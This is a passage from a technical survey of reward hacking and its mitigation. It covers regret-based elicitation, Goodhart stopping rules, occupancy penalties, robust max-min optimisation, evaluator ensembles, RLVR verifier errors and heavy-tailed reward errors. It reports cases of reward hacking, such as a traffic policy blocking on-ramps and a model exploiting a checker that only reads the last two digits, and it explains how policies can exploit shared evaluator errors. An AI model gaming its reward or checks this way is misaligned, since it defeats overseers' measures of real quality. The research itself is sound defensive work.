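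### Deciding when to ask

The system can also use maximum regret to decide when it needs more information. If the minimax regret is low enough, it can stop asking questions, even if the individual rewards are still only vaguely known. If the regret is too high, the calculation identifies a reward function and an alternative policy that does better than the chosen policy under that function. A question can reduce the regret only if it concerns a reward that affects one of those two policies.

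Regan and Boutilier built a procedure on this. The system asks whether an action in some state is worth at least a certain number of points. It sets that number at the midpoint of the remaining range, so either answer halves the range. To choose which action to ask about, it multiplies the width of each action's range by how often either of the two policies takes that action, and picks the action with the largest result.

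A test of this method used 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. On average, the system needed fewer than 50 questions to find a nearly optimal policy and fewer than 100 to reach one that was provably optimal. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty about the rewards made no difference to which policy was best. A simpler procedure that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 16%, but it reduced regret more slowly.

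In a second test, the system divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action to value. Questions chosen by regret covered about 12% of them, while questions chosen by the worst-case rule covered 68% and reduced regret more slowly. People who narrow down a candidate set by hand therefore need to settle only the disagreements that would change the policy, even if the candidates disagree about thousands of rewards.

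### Why true reward rises and then falls

Regan and Boutilier's method requires a limit on each reward, which is hard to provide when the objective is a learned model with millions of possible inputs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) requires only one number, the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward.

The angle comes from treating policies as points. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never act at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's value under that reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

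Karwowski and colleagues compare two rewards by removing the parts that can't affect the choice between policies and measuring the angle between what remains. An angle of 0 degrees means the two rewards rank all policies identically, while at 90 degrees, moving straight in the direction of one reward leaves the other unchanged.

Suppose an optimiser starts in the middle of the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first nothing is in the way, so it goes straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward must rise too.

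Eventually the optimiser reaches a face, where the policy has stopped taking some action and can't reduce its frequency any further. The optimiser then has to move along the face. This still raises the proxy, but the new direction may lower the true reward. In two dimensions, the true reward can fall in this way only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face.

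The optimiser will usually hit several faces. At each one it changes direction, the proxy starts rising more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall. This explains why harder optimisation is riskier, and why proxies at a small angle to the true reward tend to fail later or not at all.

### A stopping rule and its cost

The same geometry shows when to stop optimizing the proxy. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let the proxy's full rate be its gain per unit of distance when no face is in the way. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the next step lowers some reward within angle θ of the proxy exactly when the proxy's actual gain per unit of distance is less than sin θ times its full rate.

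For example, if θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5. If the optimiser is sliding along a face and the proxy is rising at 70% of its full rate, every candidate is still improving. If the rate drops to 40%, at least one candidate would get worse, so the optimiser should stop. Applying the rule requires only the proxy, the policy's occupancy measure and θ.

The rule stops at the policy on the path with the best worst-case value, as long as the proxy's gains per unit of distance keep shrinking, as they do under steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues also give a formula for the best worst-case policy anywhere in the solid. This policy maximizes the part of the occupancy measure in the proxy's direction, minus a penalty, proportional to tan θ, for the part at right angles to it.

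They tested the rule in small grid worlds, some with a cliff to avoid, and in tree-shaped and randomly generated decision processes. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by moving in steps from it to the other. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends heavily on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The number of states didn't significantly affect the size of the fall, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to tiny problems.

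The stopping rule prevented the fall every time. It also sacrificed a lot of true reward, from about 10% on average in the randomly generated processes to about 44% in the cliff worlds. In the four fifths of experiments with no fall to prevent, stopping early could only reduce reward. The rule stops as soon as a single candidate would get worse, even if nearly all the others would keep improving.

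The system can treat the stopping point as a time to ask for information, as Regan and Boutilier do with regret. Karwowski and colleagues describe a version in which the system requests a better proxy, with a smaller θ, and continues instead of stopping for good. They proved that it ends at the optimal policy if the requests can eventually bring θ down to zero.

The guarantee holds only if the angle θ is large enough to include the true reward. Otherwise, the result can be as bad as optimising the proxy with no rule.

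The angle also gives common and rare behaviour equal weight. Suppose two rewards are identical on 10 of 100 kinds of behaviour and unrelated on the other 90. The cosine of the angle over all 100 is only about 0.1, so the angle is about 84 degrees, and the rule would stop almost as soon as the optimiser met a face. If the policy had only ever shown the first 10 kinds, the proxy would look perfect, and a designer would probably guess a much smaller angle.

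### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how well the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, which a designer can observe. Their correlation r weights each action in each state by its occupancy under that policy, so behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows hardly affects r.

In a traffic simulator, a system that optimised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely but cars on the ramps never arrived. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so this behaviour had hardly affected the correlation between speed and commuting time.

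Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy that grows as the policy's occupancy measure moves away from the reference policy's. They measure this distance by the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference policy's for each action in each state, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If a policy keeps only a third of what the reference policy did, in the same proportions, χ² is 2. If it keeps only 1%, χ² is 99, while the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. The chi-squared divergence therefore penalises behaviour that was rare under the reference policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

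The penalty is σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. It is zero when the correlation r is 1.

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in actions instead. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, a small change in its actions, and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

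The reference policy there scored −72,600 on patient health, and optimising the proxy with no penalty lowered this to −599,000. The best penalty on actions gave −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy, while the best penalty on occupancy gave −47,600. Occupancy penalties also did better in the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator and a small tomato-watering game. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice.

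### The worst reward in the correlated set

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng treat every reward with the stated correlation with the proxy as a candidate and look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. Taking the minimum over several learned reward models applies the same rule to a much smaller set.

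They found an exact formula for the worst case. Let E[proxy] be the new policy's average proxy score, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. If the true reward is in the set, then

change in true reward ≥ r·E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[proxy]²),

where the change is in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy.

The formula splits the policy's move away from the reference policy into two parts. One lies along the proxy and has length E[proxy]. The other is perpendicular to the proxy and has length √(χ² − E[proxy]²), and the proxy score doesn't show whether this part is good or bad. The true reward splits the same way, with a component of r along the proxy and √(1 − r²) perpendicular to it. In the worst case, the perpendicular part of the true reward points in the opposite direction to the perpendicular part of the policy's move.

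Suppose E[proxy] is 1 and χ² is 2. With r = 0.8, the bound is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1, or +0.2, so the policy must be better than the reference policy. With r = 0.6, the bound is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2, so the policy might be worse. The guarantee disappears when r falls below about 0.71. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier bound gives slightly lower values here, about +0.19 and −0.22.

Neither bound's formula includes the true reward, so designers can estimate either bound during training and use it as a warning signal. If r is right, a positive value means that the policy has improved. The policy may still have improved when the value is negative, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

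The guarantee runs out quickly under strong optimisation. The table assumes a system that gives one output at a time and keeps only those with the highest proxy scores, with the scores normally distributed. It compares the guaranteed change at r = 0.8 with what would happen in the mild case, where the proxy's errors are also normally distributed noise.

| Share of outputs kept | E[proxy] | χ² | Guaranteed change | Change in the mild case | r needed for a guarantee |
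|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.09 | 2 | +0.33 | +0.87 | 0.64 |
| 1/10 | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 | +1.40 | 0.81 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 99 | −3.62 | +2.13 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with either a large improvement or a disaster, and the gap between these outcomes widens as selection gets stricter.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with the occupancy penalty in the same kinds of environment. In the chatbot environment, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The true rewards below are in each environment's own units, and the worst cases are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

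| Environment | True reward: reference policy | True reward: occupancy penalty | True reward: max-min | Worst case: occupancy penalty | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
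| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In all five environments, the max-min policies had a better worst case than the occupancy-penalty policies and a higher true reward than the reference policy. The occupancy penalty gave a higher true reward than max-min in three environments, but in the pandemic simulator its policy did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

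Some of the gain came from estimating the occupancy ratio more accurately. Both methods estimate it with a classifier, a small network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and the original code for the occupancy penalty barely trained it. When Liu and colleagues trained the classifier properly and kept the old penalty, the true reward in the pandemic and diabetes simulators was almost the same as with max-min. The worst case in the pandemic simulator was still −4.46 million, so the new objective accounts for most of the improvement in that worst case.

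All the worst cases in the table are negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to match the reference policy. Keeping the reference policy unchanged would have scored zero, which is better than any of them on the measure that max-min is meant to maximise, so the training evidently did not find the best worst-case policy. The theorem does not explain the good true rewards, which are experimental results.

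### Which features drive the worst case

The set of all rewards correlated with the proxy includes many that no person would want. Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower set, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In the traffic simulator, the proxy's features were speed, smooth acceleration and headway (the distance between cars).

The worst case is then a short list of weights that a designer can read. For the max-min traffic policy, almost all the weight was on headway (0.96, compared with 0.01 for speed and 0.02 for acceleration), so a designer might check whether the cars were driving too close together. The diagnosis applies only to the policy that produced it. While the linear version was training, the largest weight was usually on acceleration, and the weight on headway fell almost to zero.

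The policies trained with this narrower set had guaranteed worst cases of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator, as long as the true reward used only the proxy's features. But the true traffic reward used commuting time in place of speed, and the true pandemic reward included a political cost that the proxy left out. With the correct features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A narrower set gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to leave out the true objective.

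### Choosing the correlation

Designers must supply r themselves, and a poor choice can undo the benefit. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four environments. These are the values that gave a higher true reward than the reference policy:

| Environment | Values of r that beat the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 to 0.9 |
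| Diabetes | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomato watering | 0.2 to 0.6 |

No single value of r worked in all four environments. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r, around 0.3 or 0.4, without better information. They base this advice on the traffic and tomato environments, and it would have failed in the other two. In theory, a low r should be safe because it assumes less about the proxy and should keep the policy close to the reference policy. The poor results at low values are probably another sign that training did not solve the intended optimization problem.

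They also suggest estimating r from a sample of the reference policy's actions for which somebody has measured the true reward. This could take many measurements. If 100 independent samples show a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79. The guarantee in the worked example above requires 0.71, so 100 samples are not enough to tell whether the policy is safe. Even with 1,000 samples, the interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.73, which still includes 0.71.

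Another suggestion is to use regret again. Each possible r has a best achievable worst case, and the system could choose the policy that never falls far short of it, whichever r is correct. Liu and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

Even an exact value of r barely limits what the true reward for rare behaviour could be. Suppose the reference policy does something once in 10,000 actions, and the proxy gives it an average score. If r is 0.8, the true reward for that behaviour could still be 60 standard deviations below average, because the behaviour is too rare to affect the correlation much.

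Both bounds assume that the new policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does. If it does anything else, the candidate set includes rewards that make the new behaviour arbitrarily bad, so the worst case is unbounded.

This matters in practice because optimisation tends to produce new behaviour. Liu and colleagues left such behaviour out of their worst-case figures and reported its frequency separately. In the tomato game, it made up about 1 part in 100,000 of the max-min policy's occupancy and 25 parts in 100,000 with the occupancy penalty. If the worst possible reward were −100,000, the worst case would fall from −1.4 to about −2.4 for the max-min policy and from −1.5 to about −26.5 with the occupancy penalty. In the pandemic and diabetes simulators, the classifier detected no new behaviour, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events.

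Designers could cover more behaviour by making the reference policy act more randomly. In the tomato game, for instance, 10% of its actions were random. But the proxy would then also have to correlate with the true reward on the strange behaviour this produces, and someone would have to measure the true reward there to check.

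## What disagreement among evaluators can and cannot reveal

The guarantees in the last section assume that the true objective belongs to a known set. Most ensembles in use lack this assurance, so developers need to know what they can learn about the evaluators' errors from the scores alone. In a small statistical model by Afrin and Shihab, disagreement measures only the errors that the evaluators don't share, while optimising their average score mostly exploits the errors they do share.

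### Splitting a score into quality and error

Suppose J evaluators score several outputs that a model has written for the same prompt. Each evaluator's score for an output is

score = quality + offset + error.

Quality is the output's true value. The offset raises or lowers an evaluator's scores for every output to a given prompt by the same amount, so it can't change which output scores highest. A search can exploit only the error, which varies from one output to the next and averages zero over the starting policy's outputs.

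The scores also have to be on a common scale, which developers should set using separate data. Otherwise the scores may differ only because they use different units.

Now suppose that each evaluator's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two evaluators have correlation r. To find the variance of the mean error, we square the sum of the J errors. This gives J squared terms, which average s² each, and J(J − 1) products of two different errors, which average rs² each. Dividing by J² gives

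Var(mean error) = s² × (1/J + (J − 1)r/J).

Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the average squared distance between the evaluators' scores and their mean. For any list of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the mean plus this average squared distance. If the evaluators have the same offset, it follows that s² is the variance of the mean error plus the expected disagreement, so

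expected disagreement = s² × (1 − r)(J − 1)/J.

Averaging the evaluators' scores therefore removes only the part of the error variance that shows up as disagreement. The evaluators share the remaining error, so comparing their scores does not reveal it.

With four evaluators, s² = 1 and r = 0.5, the mean error has a variance of 0.625 and the expected disagreement is 0.375. If the evaluators' errors were independent, the variance would be 0.25. The effective number of evaluators, J/(1 + (J − 1)r), is the number of independent evaluators that would give an equally accurate mean. Here it is 1.6, and adding evaluators cannot raise it above 1/r, which is 2.

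### Choosing the best of 32 outputs

The optimizer's curse also applies when a system selects the output with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab show that, leaving aside the offset, the score of the output selected by best-of-n exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the mean error. This bound holds if the errors are no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with that variance.

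The table gives this bound for n = 32, with s² = 1 and r = 0.5. The last column gives the average overstatement if errors and true quality are both normally distributed and quality also has a variance of 1.

| Evaluators | Effective number | Variance of mean error | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement | Overstatement in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0 | 2.63 | 1.46 |
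| 2 | 1.3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 2.08 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 1.95 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.86 | 0.84 |

Going from one evaluator to four removes most of the overstatement that extra evaluators can remove. The bound never drops below 1.86.

A second bound, on regret relative to the best of the 32, is twice as large and very loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and n, with 50,000 prompts each. The average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average regret was at most 12% of its bound.

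Both bounds also apply to a search that depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given all the information available to the search. Training a policy against the evaluators can break this condition, because it moves the policy towards outputs that the evaluators overrate.

In this model, if the errors are normal and equally correlated, the mean error and the disagreement are statistically independent, so selecting for a high mean score doesn't change the expected disagreement. A developer who optimises the mean score of four evaluators and monitors their disagreement would see it stay at 0.375, even though the average overstatement rises from 0 to 1.01.

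Leaving some evaluators out of the optimisation works better. If the system picks the best of 32 options according to evaluator A alone, A's score for that option is too high by 1.46 on average. The other three evaluators' scores are too high by 0.73, because they share half of A's error. The gap between A's score and theirs is therefore 0.73, which reveals half of A's error.

Real evaluators may behave differently, because their errors can grow on unfamiliar outputs. If shared and individual errors grow together, disagreement will rise even when the system optimises the mean. Developers can't tell from the model whether the errors grow together, so they have to test it.

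### Low disagreement can mean high risk

Two hypothetical panels, each with four evaluators, show how misleading disagreement can be. In both panels, each evaluator's error has a variance of 1, but the panels differ in how much of that variance comes from shared rather than individual error.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of mean error | Effective number | Bound for best-of-32 |
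|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.1 | 2.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 3.1 | 1.50 |

The mean of the first panel's evaluators is hardly more accurate than a single evaluator, although a developer might find it reassuring that they almost always agree. The second panel's evaluators disagree nine times as much, but the error of their mean has about a third of the variance.

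Filtering out every output with high disagreement has the same problem, because it removes many cases where individual errors would have largely cancelled out and keeps the cases where all the evaluators make the same mistake.

Disagreement might still help developers choose training examples. Afrin and Shihab tested this in a small pilot, training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on either high-disagreement prompts or random ones. In three pairs of runs, a separate evaluator scored the model trained on high-disagreement prompts higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot doesn't show whether choosing prompts this way helps. In both conditions, the labels came from the ensemble's mean score, which could not have corrected an error its members shared.

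### What disagreement proves

If two graders give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but even complete agreement doesn't show whether they are right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this asymmetry to check graders without an answer key in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*.

Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works through an example in which two graders, GPT-4 and a group of human researchers, marked each of 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. They disagreed on nine pairs, so they made at least nine mistakes between them, and one of them must have made at least five. The worse grader's accuracy is therefore at most 80%, but we can't tell from the disagreements which grader is worse.

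The graders had made 10 and 11 mistakes, judged by the votes of other human experts. Nine disagreements can account for at most 18 of the 21 mistakes, so both graders gave the same wrong answer on some pairs.

Corrada-Emmanuel also draws the stronger conclusion, from each grader's totals, that at least one grader must be right less than half the time on at least one of the three kinds of pair. This is true, but the totals don't prove it. One grader gave 5 first-answer wins, 10 second-answer wins and 10 ties, and the other gave 4, 18 and 3. If the correct totals were 5, 15 and 5, both graders could have been right at least 60% of the time on every kind of pair.

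### Why scores alone cannot expose a shared error

Suppose every evaluator in a panel gives an extra point to answers with a confident tone. Confident answers may be one point better, or tone may be irrelevant and the evaluators may all be making the same error. The scores are identical in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish the cases using the mean, the disagreement or anything else calculated from the scores.

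Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If we take any quantity that varies between outputs and averages to zero, add it to quality, and subtract it from every evaluator's error, every score stays the same but the shared error changes. Scoring more outputs therefore doesn't reveal the shared error, and neither does adding evaluators with the same fault. To find it, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

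The same limit applies to a single automatic checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a language model when its answer passes a check, such as a set of tests for a program. Some wrong answers also pass. The paper compares a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the checker accepts the same answers in both cases, the training records look the same, so an alarm based only on those records will go off equally often in both.

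They also show that no correction based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct answers. A correction that helps in one case does harm in another where the correct and incorrect answers are swapped.

Their experiment shows how much difference outside evidence can make. A small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the checker would accept. After 20 rounds of ordinary RLVR, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

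Moya and colleagues then audited some accepted answers to find out whether they were correct, and used the results to push the model away from accepted errors. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits in this experiment were always right, which is hard to ensure when the task is to write a good essay.

### Anchors and their own errors

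An anchor is a source of evidence about quality from outside the ensemble. The best kind is an exact check, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. When no exact check is available, researchers often use a gold evaluator, as Gao and colleagues did.

A noisy anchor makes a panel look worse than it is. Researchers estimate an evaluator's error by subtracting the anchor's score from the evaluator's. If the anchor rates an output one point too low, every evaluator appears to rate it one point too high. The anchor's noise therefore looks exactly like a shared error, and it doesn't change how much the evaluators disagree.

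In the earlier example with four evaluators, the mean error had a variance of 0.625. If the anchor has independent noise with a variance of 1, the estimate of that variance rises to 1.625, and the effective number of evaluators appears to be 1.2 instead of 1.6.

Using two anchors can remove this distortion. Researchers estimate the errors once with each anchor, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of estimates. Each anchor's noise appears in only one set, so it averages out. In a simulation with 200,000 draws and a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab estimated the variance as 1.626 with one noisy anchor and 0.623 with two.

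This works only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. If the anchors share noise, the panel will still look worse than it is. Sharing the evaluators' errors is more dangerous because it makes the panel look better than it is. For example, if both anchors also overrate confident answers, subtracting their scores cancels the shared error. An exact check paired with a reward model is therefore more credible than two reward models.

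Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, their rankings of outputs correlated at 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to rank outputs in opposite orders. The panel's estimated regret on those prompts was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other, and the experiment could not show which estimate was more accurate.

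### Audits of real evaluators

In their first audit, Afrin and Shihab used reward models from three families to score outputs from two small language models, with another reward model as the anchor. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators. With best-of-32 selection, using four evaluators instead of one cut overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively.

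These figures are only suggestive. The audit tried just one panel of four, so the improvement could come from the particular evaluators in that panel. The anchor's noise may also have lowered the effective number.

A second audit fixed both problems. It used five reward models, all 31 panels they can form, and 320 GSM8K questions with an exact check of the answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each question. Afrin and Shihab used 120 questions to fit the aggregation rules, 80 to estimate error variances, and the remaining 120 to test the results.

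They compared six rules on the full panel. Four were the plain mean, the minimum, the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, and the single evaluator that had done best on the fitting data. The fifth weighted the evaluators to minimise the variance of the combined error. The sixth was CARE, a published method designed to separate quality from shared influences by making assumptions about their structure.

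The plain mean selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, the best single evaluator on 9, CARE on 11, and the other three rules on 13 each. None of these differences from the mean is statistically reliable. The rules that scored 13 beat the mean by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 4.

At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 of the test problems, so a perfect selector would have scored 44. All six rules failed to pick a correct answer on most of those problems. However, only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test was hard and produced few successes for comparing the rules.

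The full panel selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single evaluator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139), a much clearer result. The best single evaluator overstated its choices by 0.104 more than the panel mean did. As in the first audit, averaging reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice of answer.

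Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a limit on overstatement without assuming normal errors. Their certificate requires only that scores stay within a known range and that the anchors meet the independence conditions. They estimate the error variance from pairs of answers to the same problem, then add an allowance for sampling error.

With 80 pairs, the typical variance estimate was 0.017 and the allowance was about 0.61. The certified limit was therefore as large as the scoring range permits in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and n, which made it uninformative, though still valid. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

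### When errors have heavy tails

All the bounds for best-of-32 assume that extreme errors are very rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. For example, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, one output in a thousand has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 100. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 10 almost never happens.

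Searching over more outputs is much riskier when errors have heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest of n errors grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail and normally distributed errors have θ = 2. Going from 32 outputs to 1,024 doubles log n, which multiplies this term by about 1.4 for normally distributed errors but by 4 if θ is 0.5.

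*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true value plus independent error and selects only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold rises, the selected outputs end up with no more true value on average than random outputs, because an extremely high score almost always results from a huge error. If extreme errors are rare enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit as the threshold rises.

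A high correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. Under this rule, selecting more strictly than about the top half may be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. The limit is the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would require 0.99995.

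How well disagreement in an ensemble reveals heavy-tailed errors depends on whether the evaluators share them. Suppose one of four evaluators overrates an output by 40 points and the others are accurate. The mean rises by 10 points, which may be enough for the output to be selected, but one score is 40 points above the rest. Disagreement is a good warning sign here, unlike when errors are normally distributed, and the outlier would not affect the median. If all four evaluators overrate the output by 40 points, their scores agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

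### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often limit optimisation by penalising the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can still get a very high proxy score with almost no KL divergence.

If the starting policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, it produces errors above 1,000 one time in a billion. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average proxy score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the gain is still at least 10 points and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the proxy score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 points would take at least 50 nats.

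Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. These policies need not be any better than the starting policy, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't seem to have heavy tails. The researchers scored 16,000 chatbot outputs with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for text with a very high score. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. If the chatbot produced that text 1% of the time, its average score would rise by about 0.02 and its KL divergence from its original behavior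 would be 13 nats. A stronger search might still find something worse.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured shouldn't happen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but scores ordinary ones noisily. Its errors can average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet the highest scores will go to ordinary outputs whose errors happen to be large and positive.

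Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give an example in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* where the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outputs, and optimising the proxy drives the true value to its minimum. They leave how to combine several proxies to future work.

One remedy is a penalty that reacts more strongly to rare outputs. Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. The order-2 version is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use. For the two policies above, it is 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so it rises as the exploited outputs become rarer, while the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the average proxy score can rise for a wide class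 of heavy-tailed rewards, but this doesn't guarantee that the true value will improve.

They tested the idea by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a reward model, raised to powers of up to 10. Raising the scores this way keeps their ranking but creates heavy tails. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it generally rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when they trained a model to find strings of tokens, often nonsense, that a reward model overrates.

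The penalties had the same weight in every run, though, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for orders above 1. The Rényi runs were therefore more tightly constrained, which may explain some of their stability.

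## Experiments in small simulated worlds

The scores from a set of candidate objectives can't reveal an error that all the candidates share, so researchers need another measure of quality to test the set. In a small simulated world, they can use the true objective, because they wrote it themselves. They have the system optimise a different reward, then calculate exactly how much true value it gains or loses.

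In one of the test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a goal and can push a box along the way. A separate performance score, which the robot never sees, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The robot can therefore earn its full reward and still do badly, and researchers can use the performance score to measure how badly.

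### Inverse reward design

Designers usually try out a reward in a few environments and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot treat the finished reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the goal itself.

This evidence is only about the environments the designer had in mind. If none of them contained lava, a reward that gives lava no weight and one that penalises it heavily would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot shouldn't conclude anything from the designer's choice between them.

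The method starts with a model of how designers choose rewards:

P(proxy | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

The number β represents the designer's skill. If β is zero, the designer picks a reward at random. If it is large, the designer almost always picks one that produces the best available behaviour. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

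P(true objective | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true objective) × prior probability of the true objective

The result, called the posterior, gives a probability for every candidate objective. Finding it takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to compare the written reward with all the others the designer could have written and work out what behaviour each would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two shortcuts. One compares the written reward with a random sample of alternatives. The other treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

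### A weight that training leaves undetermined

In this invented example, a robot loses 1 point for every step, and the designer also sets weights for grass and lava. The grass weight is either 0 or −2 per square, and the lava weight is −10, 0 or +10. This gives six candidate objectives, which start out equally likely.

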